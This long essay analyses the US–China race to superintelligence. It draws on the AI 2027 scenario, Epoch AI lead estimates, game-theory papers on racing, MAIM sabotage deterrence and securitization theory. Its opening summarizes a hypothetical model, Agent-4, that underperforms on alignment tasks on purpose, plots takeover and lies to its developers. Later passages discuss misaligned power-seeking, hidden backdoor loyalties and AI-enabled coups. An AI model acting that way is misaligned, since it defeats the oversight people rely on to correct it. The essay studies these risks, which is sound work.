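In September, OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. It gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal signals also suggest that it often thinks about deception and taking over. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. China is only two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

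In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain uses almost none of its lead for alignment. It retrains the model a little and changes the written rules it is supposed to follow, which makes the warning signs disappear without fixing the problem. The company has perhaps ten human alignment researchers working on the secret project. By November the lead has grown to three months, and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

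In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. They then build a model that reasons in plain English, which makes its plots easy to spot. The new model speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December the American lead is gone.

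The United States recovers its lead with computing power. The president has forced five other American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which now has half of the world's supply and five times as much as DeepCent. In January, about three months after the vote, the researchers have a model that is readable and aligned. By February OpenBrain is slightly ahead again, and its cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%.

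So the original lead runs out before the researchers have solved the problem. The project is saved because it has more chips and its researchers quickly find a method that works. Chips matter for Aschenbrenner's argument too, because a pause uses up a lead in models but not a lead in computing power. Suppose a country with a two-month lead stops for six months and ends up four months behind. If its chips then let it work twice as fast as its rival, it catches up in another four months, but this doesn't help if the rival gains a decisive advantage first.

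The quick solution is harder to count on. In AI 2027, the researchers succeed in a few months. If they had needed two years, the committee would have had to vote again with far less of the lead left. Even in this ending, some researchers beg for more time the following April, when OpenBrain has just built a superintelligence and they disagree about whether it is aligned. OpenBrain moves on to still more capable designs because DeepCent is close behind. The safety case seems sound, but AI systems wrote most of it. AI 2027 favors slowing down over racing but does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

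DeepCent's leaders also suspect that their model is misaligned. They can't slow down without falling further behind, so they choose a quick method that everyone hopes will work, but it fails. The weaker side takes the bigger risk, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when teams know only their own strength.

### How far ahead the United States is

On the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

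A six-month delay would leave the United States one month ahead with the average gap of seven months, two months behind with the smallest gap of four months, and eight months ahead with the largest gap of 14 months. All of these gaps are well short of Aschenbrenner's two years. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment, and even one year would use up more than the average gap unless China slowed down too.

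Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. This gap is different from America's lead over China, but the two are easy to confuse because many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

The gap between open and closed models is an imperfect measure of the American lead over China, because OpenAI and Google have released open models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. If an American company openly released its best model, the gap between open and closed models would vanish, but the American lead would remain at least until Chinese companies had learned from the model. The open-closed gap is more useful for estimating how long a dangerous ability takes to reach people who can download a model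 but couldn't build one.

Neither figure covers unreleased models, and companies in either country might have much better systems than the ones they sell. Those unreleased systems matter more for alignment than for customers, because companies would use an automated AI researcher internally before releasing it.

The length of the lead in months also depends on how one measures it. The four-month gap Epoch AI reports corresponds to eight points on its index. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of eight points takes almost seven months.

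The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 shows how such differences arise. Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored slightly less, 150, in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro slightly more, 153.5, that November. Kimi is therefore five months behind the American models if you count from Gemini 3 Pro, and more than eight if you count from GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to each country's results, since companies release models intermittently. That seems sensible, but the scores themselves remain inexact, and Epoch's range of uncertainty for Kimi runs from 148 to 159.

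*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance. If that applied fully to Epoch's four months, the true figure would be nearly eight. The post notes that its data are imperfect and that some outside services may run the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

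The American lead is probably between four months and a year. That is enough for a short delay, if nobody steals the model.

### What a month is worth during an intelligence explosion

Epoch measures the lead at today's rate of progress. If AI systems start doing most AI research, progress will be much faster, and the same lead will mean a larger difference in ability. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's research in August 2027 goes 25 times faster than it would without AI. At that rate, OpenBrain makes 50 months of ordinary progress in algorithms in two months. Aschenbrenner similarly says that a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones.

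A lead could last longer than its length suggests if the follower's research is slower. DeepCent is two months behind, meaning that it is where OpenBrain was two months earlier. But its research goes only ten times faster than normal, so it would need five months to make up the gap, which is 50 months of progress at normal speed. OpenBrain could in theory stop for five months before DeepCent caught up. In practice DeepCent would need less time, because its research would speed up as its models improved. In the scenario, OpenBrain loses its lead within about two months, partly because it goes back to a weaker model.

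Faster progress also means that a pause gives up more of the lead. If OpenBrain stopped for six months, DeepCent would make at least five years of ordinary progress in that time. Misjudging the lead would have far worse consequences than it would now, and OpenBrain would have less time to notice the mistake.

How much a delay helps alignment depends largely on whether safety research speeds up as well. If AI systems could do reliable alignment research 25 times faster, a six-month delay would produce more than 12 years' worth of research at today's pace. If people had to check everything and could work no faster than they do now, it would produce six months' worth. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which is much closer to the first case, AI systems do most of the thinking while people read and debate their reports. *AI 2027* estimates that the same work would have taken hundreds of the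 best human researchers many years.

That is plausible for work with a clear score, but doubtful for judging whether a new system is safe. A seven-month lead might then be long enough to produce plenty of evidence but far too short to find out whether it is reliable.

### Whether a leader would spend its lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole advantage for safety, since it wants to avoid disaster and knows how likely one is. A real government would know neither its lead nor the danger precisely. If intelligence agencies put the lead at between 4 and 14 months, a cautious general would plan for 4, while a cautious alignment researcher would assume the worst about the AI system and ask for a year. The president would then get opposite advice from two people who were both right to be careful.

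The people who decide whether to slow down may also be worse off if they do. AI 2027 points out that the executives and defense officials on its committee would give up a lot of power by slowing down. A company that paused would lose customers to its American competitors long before China caught up, which gives its directors a reason to find ambiguous evidence reassuring. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but kept working on the underlying model, so that decision is weak evidence that a company would stop its research for six months.

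A larger lead doesn't remove the pressure to keep going. A government that is barely ahead can say it has no time to spare, but if it pulls away it can say, like OpenBrain's leaders, that there is no reason to stop. President Trump made this last argument against Amodei's proposal in September 2026. If officials wait until the dangerous moment to decide how much of the lead to use for safety, they will probably use very little. They could make a delay more likely by agreeing beforehand which test results would trigger one and how long it would last, though a later president could abandon the agreement.

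Some people who take the danger seriously want far more time than any lead could provide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay that calls for spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The largest gap Epoch has measured would cover only 14 months of that, so the essay proposes that the United States and China agree to a slowdown each can verify.

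## The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

A country can use a lead to work on alignment only if its rivals don't interfere in the meantime. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford argue that rivals who believe what American racers believe would have good reason to interfere. Katzke and Futerman assume that racers are right about superintelligence and work out what else would follow.

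### From the case for racing to its dangers

The argument starts with two beliefs that anyone who wants to race must hold. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, since otherwise coming second would be tolerable. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival, without which there would be nobody to race against.

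Katzke and Futerman think an advantage could be decisive only if military power jumped very quickly and by enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. If AI grew more powerful gradually, other countries could use their own projects to keep up, or see where the leader was heading and interfere.

They infer a risk of war from these beliefs. If China thinks an American superintelligence could disarm it, the project threatens its survival as soon as success looks likely, and China has to act before the system exists. It might attack data centers or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, gambling that the United States wouldn't reply with nuclear weapons.

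Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without running this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States doesn't need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be very hard for a project that needs so much power and so many chips and researchers. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is close and the United States has no lead that would give it time to work on safety.

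This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. A two-year lead would provide time for alignment, but China would also realize it was going to lose. If the lead were only two months, China would still have some hope, but there would be almost no time for alignment. If the United States paused for six months during an intelligence explosion, China would have six more months to attack. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger in Situational Awareness.

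Better security doesn't solve this either. China has less reason to attack if its spies can steal American research, but then the lead disappears. Stopping the theft would give China more reason to attack, because it would lose its cheapest way of keeping up. Moving the work to a few secure sites, as The Project would, also gives an attacker fewer targets to hit.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the racers' beliefs make it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its maker's army too. It would also have to be far ahead of every rival's AI. That suggests very fast progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop new ways to control it. A race would also take people and chips away from that work.

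Even if developers can control a superintelligence, the few people in charge of it have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. A project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy at home.

Some of these steps follow from the racers' beliefs, while others require further judgments.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A rival sees the American project as a threat to its survival | Deduction, if the rival doesn't trust American promises |
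| The rival attacks or sabotages the project | Judgment about how much risk governments accept |
| Losing control of a decisive system endangers the country that built it | Deduction |
| Racing makes loss of control more likely | Judgment about the technology and about how competitors behave |
| The people in control could overpower their own country | Nearly deduction, if there are only a few of them |
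| They would actually do so | Judgment about people and institutions |
| Both governments would rather that nobody built it | Judgment about how large the dangers are |

The step from threat to attack is the least certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that racing is a mistake but gives several reasons to doubt that it would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the program. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing.

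A country might attack a rival's AI project even at the risk of nuclear war, a risk the United States took in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. A war could also start even if nobody tried to stop a rival's AI project. Spies can't measure an AI system's abilities as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. And an AI race would increase the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

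### When a rational government would still race

Katzke and Futerman give an example that favors racing. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If the United States holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad would go ahead, because a 10% risk is smaller than a 20% risk, even though the 10% is a risk to all of humanity.

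The example leaves out war. If racing also carried a 12% chance of a ruinous war, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%, and racing would be slightly worse than holding back. Even without a risk of war, racing would be worse if American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10%. The case against racing can therefore hold even when disaster is far from certain, but it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

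Katzke and Futerman think the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is wrong, because a country that expected its rival to hold back would want to hold back too. They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even a rather distrustful government should hold back.

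That makes cooperation look too easy. Countries race because they fear that a rival with a decisive advantage would be a catastrophe, yet here a country that holds back alone scores only one point less than if both had raced. If holding back alone scored −50, a country would have to be more than 86% sure that its rival would hold back too. If a race between both were nearly as bad, at −40, the threshold would fall to 56%. The trust a country needs therefore depends heavily on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race and perhaps lose.

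Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same kind of game in stages. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not dominate anyone.

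At that point a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it scores 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It has a reason to hold back only after the paper raises the score for mutual restraint to 5, partly because cooperation would reduce the risks further. The paper says that the order of the scores matters more than the exact numbers, which is fair, but the final order assumes that cooperation works, and supporters of racing doubt that.

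### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of attack to deter bids for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, whose center organized the 2023 statement on extinction, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If every major power can sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, each has a reason not to attempt it. The methods range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers.

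The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which deters an attack by threatening retaliation afterward. Under MAIM, a rival instead acts before the system is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. If they are right, a Manhattan Project for AGI would invite sabotage, especially if the government announced that its purpose was to dominate China.

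Hendrycks and Khoja think such sabotage is feasible. Large data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of their best chips for months or years. The cheap attack described in the Gladstone report supports their point about data centers.

Under MAIM, both sides' fear of sabotage would give them time for alignment research, so neither would need a lead. But Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. This advice can conflict with preventing the theft of models, since guards and isolated networks keep out saboteurs as well as spies.

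Critics doubt that a rival could detect a bid for superintelligence in time. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a warning from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND that poor intelligence could provoke a premature attack. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

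The second answer is correct, but it shows only that MAIM shares a problem with ordinary racing. Proposed ways to reduce the problem include data center inspections and checks on chip locations, but rivals would have to agree to most of these before they could rely on them.

They also propose treating fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to AI that helps human researchers, as a red line that would justify sabotage. Outsiders now have more trouble telling whether a company has crossed this line, because OpenAI claims to have an automated research intern. A Chinese analyst would have to find out how many decisions people at the company still make, which satellite photographs of a data center don't show.

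Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could let its AI systems take over the last parts of its research without anyone outside knowing.

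Even if a rival noticed, the threat might not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a country that gives up its project for fear of sabotage loses roughly what sabotage would have cost it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined country towards less risky methods and make it spend money on defenses. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn how aggressive it was. This is a reasonable reply, but Hendrycks and Khoja are then defending something weaker than assured malfunction, because the bid might still succeed, only more slowly.

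Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to become harder. A government project would be better guarded than today's companies and could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its security flaws. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a country might fire them at the wrong data center. They also expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make giant data centers unnecessary, so deterrence could at most delay superintelligence.

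They are unsure whether the delay would help alignment overall. Researchers would have more time, but each government would also want AI systems that could defeat a powerful enemy, and training them for that might encourage them to seek power. This uncertainty seems justified. The prediction that a rival would try to sabotage a bid for dominance is more convincing than the hope that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, since one frightened government is enough for an attempt at sabotage, but peace would depend on several governments understanding one another's limits.

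### Dangers that alignment doesn't remove

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, both philosophers, also object to the idea that alignment would make a race safe. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

1. A misaligned system takes power from humans.
2. A person or group uses an aligned system to dominate everyone else.
3. A country starts a preventive war to keep a rival from getting AGI.
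4. Rapid changes damage one institution after another until society can't recover.
5. People gradually hand over decisions to obedient AI systems, because those who don't are unable to compete.

The last of these can happen even if every AI system obeys. A company whose AI sets prices in seconds will beat one that waits for a manager's approval, so the slower company stops requiring approval. If the same thing happens in banks, armies and ministries, people may eventually lose the ability to change course. Technical alignment removes only the first danger on the list, though an aligned AI might help with the others. Addressing most of those also requires new laws, agreements between governments or changes in how institutions work, and a race leaves less time for these.

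A good argument for racing is that researchers need capable models to learn how to align them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but reply that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop building stronger models. A test that shows a model deceiving its developers has little value if they will train a stronger one next week regardless. Methods for controlling AI that work only up to a certain level of ability also have little value unless someone keeps the models below that level.

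People who make this argument also point out that racing shortens the time researchers have with each model. If developers would normally replace a model after 12 months and a race doubles their speed, safety researchers still see every generation but have only six months to study each one. AI systems could do some of this research faster, but a country in a race has a strong reason to use them for capabilities instead. This point matters more for the race with China than the list of dangers does, because it applies even if a government cares only about alignment.

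### Whom an aligned system obeys

Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with obedient robot police and AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent using nearly perfect lie detectors. Such a dictator would have solved alignment, perhaps with a method his engineers stole from California. Progress in alignment research could therefore help him as much as it helps a democracy.

The problem exists in the United States too. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "internal dictators". If machines did soldiers' work, a general who wanted to overthrow the government would no longer need thousands of people to follow him.

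Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in their 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it when they suggest that researchers study whether MAIM would also concentrate power.

A government project would offer several opportunities for a coup, and secrecy and haste would make all of them easier. The official in charge could order the system to carry one out. An engineer could secretly train the system to obey him, much like the hypothetical Chinese backdoor in an American model that the Gladstone report describes. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable system for some months and use it to plan, hack and blackmail before anyone else knew what it could do.

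Katzke and Futerman argue that the system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. But developers also need to be able to retrain the system when they find mistakes, and whoever can retrain it can remove those principles. If nobody can retrain it, the developers have given up much of their control. Requiring several institutions to approve any change, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes with her Board, would partly solve this, but only if the institutions remain independent of one another and the system has no hidden loyalty.

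Solving alignment could increase the risk of misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that alignment works and a 20% chance that whoever controls a working system uses it to seize power. The risk of a runaway system is then 50%, and the risk of a seizure of power is 10%. If research raises the chance that alignment works to 90%, the risk of a runaway system falls to 10%, but the risk of a seizure of power rises to 18%. The research is still well worth doing because the total risk falls from 60% to 28%, but most of the remaining risk is that people use the system to seize power.

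Success at alignment could also make the race worse. A reliable alignment method would remove a government's selfish reason for caution. Its rival would then have more reason to fear domination, because the first country could use its superintelligence as a weapon. Rendall and colleagues add that apparent success might make everyone complacent, as the long absence of nuclear war has done with nuclear weapons. An aligned system might not stay aligned, particularly if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

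### If only one side holds back

Racers can accept most of this and still ask what happens if the United States holds back and China doesn't. As Amodei warns, Americans would then face both loss of control and Chinese domination, with no say in how carefully Chinese engineers worked. A superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party could do more harm to American democracy than an American one. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, racers would prefer that it be a country with courts, elections and a free press.

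This is a strong answer, and the critics don't fully meet it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They say no government faces that situation, because no rival is certain to race and each country's racing makes the other more likely to race. Many supporters of racing would say they are close enough to certain that China will race regardless. So the critics have to show that American restraint would make a real difference to what China does, and that requires evidence about China that game theory can't supply.

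They must also show that the United States could respond in time if China cheated. Roughly, detecting the cheating and responding to it must together take less time than China needs to finish. Suppose China secretly restarts its program and needs 12 months. If American intelligence notices after five months and the United States needs nine more to catch up, it is two months too late. If it can sabotage the program within a month of noticing, it has six months to spare. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore see deterrence as a way to enforce agreements. Katzke and Futerman are confident that satellites would detect the enormous data centers a superintelligence project needs, though they admit that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could change this.

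Critics of racing may find it hardest to show that American leaders would prefer mutual restraint to victory. Katzke and Futerman treat each country as a single actor that wants to survive. War and loss of control threaten a president along with everyone else, but concentrated power threatens only the people who don't hold it. A president who expected to control the superintelligence might not see that concentration of power as a danger. It gives Congress and voters an excellent reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter the president, who decides whether to have one.

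The racers' answer is weaker against milder forms of restraint. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the broader American policy of staying ahead of China in technology. The United States could keep its advantage in chips, improve security and continue alignment research without trying to set off an intelligence explosion. It could then resume racing quickly if China began one, which would make holding back much less risky. But the same data centers and many of the same researchers would serve either policy, so China would have to judge from outside which one the United States was following.

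## The argument that the race story helps to create the race

Critics of racing have to show that American restraint would affect what China does. Some of them think American talk of a race already affects it. If the United States believes that its survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, it may act in ways that convince China that its own survival depends on getting there first.

### Securitization

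Scholars of international relations call the first step securitization. In the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the relevant audience agrees, it accepts measures it would normally reject, such as war, secrecy or detention without trial.

The number of deaths doesn't determine which dangers get this treatment. Road accidents kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, and Congress deals with them through ordinary traffic and car safety laws. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two wars and mass surveillance.

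The aim of securitization is usually to protect a country. When the aim is to protect humanity as a whole, scholars call it macrosecuritization. The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI was an attempt at macrosecuritization.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his dissertation on why countries so often fail to restrain dangerous technologies together. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces its abstract. Sears argues that no world government can act for humanity, so the result depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders hear two accounts of the same danger, one in which the technology threatens everybody, so countries should restrain themselves together, and another in which a rival with the technology threatens the nation, so the nation must get it first.

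Sears thinks three things influence which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the power and aims of the domestic groups that make security claims, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. Cooperation fails when leaders fear the rival more than the technology. He considered about ten attempts at cooperation and found partial successes on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, so failure isn't inevitable.

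### The failure to control the bomb

One of the three cases Sears studied most closely is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), this agency would have taken every technology involved in making nuclear weapons out of national control, while allowing peaceful uses such as power generation.

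The Authority would also have done its own advanced research. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the plan, the committee thought that inspectors who only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognize a new threat. The Authority would have relied more on openness than on immediate punishment, so the plan needed Soviet cooperation.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He had added swift punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Two weeks after the speech, the United States tested another atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, and the talks never produced an agreement.

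Baruch spoke in the name of humanity but offered terms that protected an American advantage. This fits Sears's theory well, but the case is hard to use as a test. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so he might have rejected any plan, however the Americans described it. If so, rivalry caused both the nationalist language and the failure, and better language would have achieved little.

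But governments did take the idea seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support. Another of Sears's cases led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, so countries that describe a danger the same way still need to check that the others keep their promises.

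### Sears's theory and Situational Awareness

In the summer of 2024, a critic who worried about catastrophic risks from AI applied this theory to Aschenbrenner's essays. The critic complained that Aschenbrenner had presented a danger to everyone as a contest between nations.

| | *Situational Awareness* | A warning on behalf of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | The United States and its democratic allies | Everyone |
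| Where the threat comes from | China, which might steal or build superintelligence first | Superintelligence itself |
| What follows | Secrecy, speed and a government project | Mutual restraint, such as a moratorium or one international project |

The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three describe the race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner also writes that he worries most that China or another adversary will steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion.

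Word counts are a crude measure, and these are a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, who devotes a whole chapter to alignment. He also believes that an American victory would be good for people elsewhere. But he ranks misalignment below other dangers, and his proposals follow from that ranking.

The critic also accuses Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning about a pause. Aschenbrenner rejects a pause partly because of the national security threat, and favors the national security approach partly because a pause is "clearly not the way". The critic argues that someone who wants to build a technology this dangerous should at least explain in detail why countries couldn't agree to wait.

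The critic's best argument is that the fear needed to gain a lead would probably keep the government from using that lead to work on alignment. Congress would pay for The Project, and researchers would accept its secrecy, only if they believed that national survival depended on winning. That fear would have to be very strong until the United States was ahead, and then weaken just as superintelligence came within reach. Governments don't usually change course that way. For example, the Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed.

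Aschenbrenner presents The Project as a prediction. The critic thinks the essays would help make it come true, and points out that scientists have previously changed how governments saw dangers such as the ozone hole and nuclear winter. In the critic's view, AGI might also cost so much that only a frightened government would pay for it. In that case, if nobody frightened the government, AGI would take longer and researchers would have more time for alignment.

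The last step of that argument is less convincing now. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, most of it outside any government project. Investors who expect large profits don't need fear of China as a reason to invest.

### Whether the essays have had this effect

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, says the essays could change Chinese policy even if no Chinese official read them. American policymakers would assume that AI is mainly a military matter, and China would copy the assumption. He argues that Chinese leaders often adopt Western ideas, and cites communism and the one-child policy, which drew on Western fears of overpopulation.

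Hanania compares AI with genetic engineering. Some Americans predicted that China, free of Western scruples, would breed a generation of geniuses. When He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, Western scientists were outraged and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania thinks China didn't pursue genetic enhancement because no other country was doing so. The examples give his theory some support, but he chose them to fit it, and China has also ignored many Western ideas.

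When Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether his essays might alert China, Aschenbrenner called it a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read them. If Hanania is right, the main concern is the essays' effect on American readers.

A Chinese policy document or a well-sourced account of a meeting would be good evidence of this effect if it gave American plans for AGI as the reason for a Chinese program. A sudden rise in Chinese spending on very large training runs after an American announcement would be weaker evidence, since a technical breakthrough could cause the same rise. Nobody seems to have found either kind of evidence. Nobody has even shown the first step, that the essays led to the congressional commission's recommendation.

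The essays can't have started the race story either, because it is at least seven years older. There is better evidence that the story as a whole has had an effect. Transformer reports that fear of a rival reaching AGI first helped motivate the American chip controls of October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how those controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and how Chinese developers adapted with less demanding models and better software. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls lead China to look for leverage of its own, possibly over Taiwan.

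China has also begun to treat AI as a security matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, and a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment. So each country does react to the other. But China has mostly tried to depend less on American technology, which any government would do if a rival cut off its supplies, and that doesn't show it has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

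### When a warning is worth its cost

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that people must sometimes give a true warning even if it makes the danger worse. Aschenbrenner expects China to notice AGI without his help, as AI takes over programming jobs and companies build trillion-dollar data centers. If he is right, silence would leave only the Americans unprepared.

A simple calculation shows what this reply depends on. Let q be the chance that China races if nobody gives the warning, and r the amount by which the warning raises that chance. Call the damage from a Chinese race U if America is unprepared and P if it is prepared. The warning is worth giving if

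(q + r) × P < q × U

Suppose the warning adds ten percentage points to the chance of a race. If there was already a 50% chance that China would race, the warning does more good than harm as long as preparation prevents more than about 17% of the damage. If the chance was only 10%, preparation would have to prevent more than half of the damage. The calculation leaves out the harm that a hurried American program could do even if China never responded, such as losing control of its own superintelligence.

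The case for Aschenbrenner's warning is strong if China was likely to race anyway, and much weaker if it wasn't. How one gives the warning also matters. Hanania would have AI companies improve their security quietly, without announcing a struggle for survival. The critic agrees that governments can protect models from theft as part of ordinary politics. This seems sensible, though it is hard to persuade companies to spend billions on security without explaining why.

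Governments can also discuss the danger without declaring an emergency. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzes 25 statements by government agencies, technical organizations and the media. It distinguishes talk of threats, which is used to name an enemy and justify extraordinary measures, from talk of risks, which leads to prevention through normal regulation. A rule requiring developers to test their models for deception is an example of such regulation, and a legislature can pass it without deciding whether China is racing.

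An appeal to humanity's survival also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, discuss Sears's work and ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. An international body that could shut down data centers anywhere would be very powerful, and the strongest countries would probably control it. Sears's theory tries to explain why the great powers don't unite against such threats, but it doesn't follow that everyone else would be safe if they did.

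### What China is trying to build

China is competing over AI, but that competition includes much more than superintelligence. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with the rich democracies in eight areas. They judge that China dominates in critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. The democracies dominate in semiconductors, cloud computing and digital applications, and have a slight edge in communications networks. Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides as level in AI models, a more favorable view of China than Epoch AI's estimate that it is seven months behind.

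A country could do very well in most of these areas without wanting superintelligence. If Chinese companies supply the world's cheap robots and smart cars, they will make a lot of money and give Beijing influence abroad. None of this requires a machine that outperforms every human scientist.

China's official plans are mostly about this wider competition. *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026), a consultant's report, says the new Five-Year Plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was "pursuing a different approach to AI", though he added that DeepSeek, Alibaba and some other companies talk about trying to achieve AGI. The Brookings article makes the same points in nearly the same words, so it and Chan's testimony count as one piece of evidence.

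The companies' statements are the best evidence for a Chinese drive towards AGI. They show that capable people in China want to build it and expect to succeed. But American companies announced the same ambition years before their government took any interest, so we can't infer what the state wants from a company's goal.

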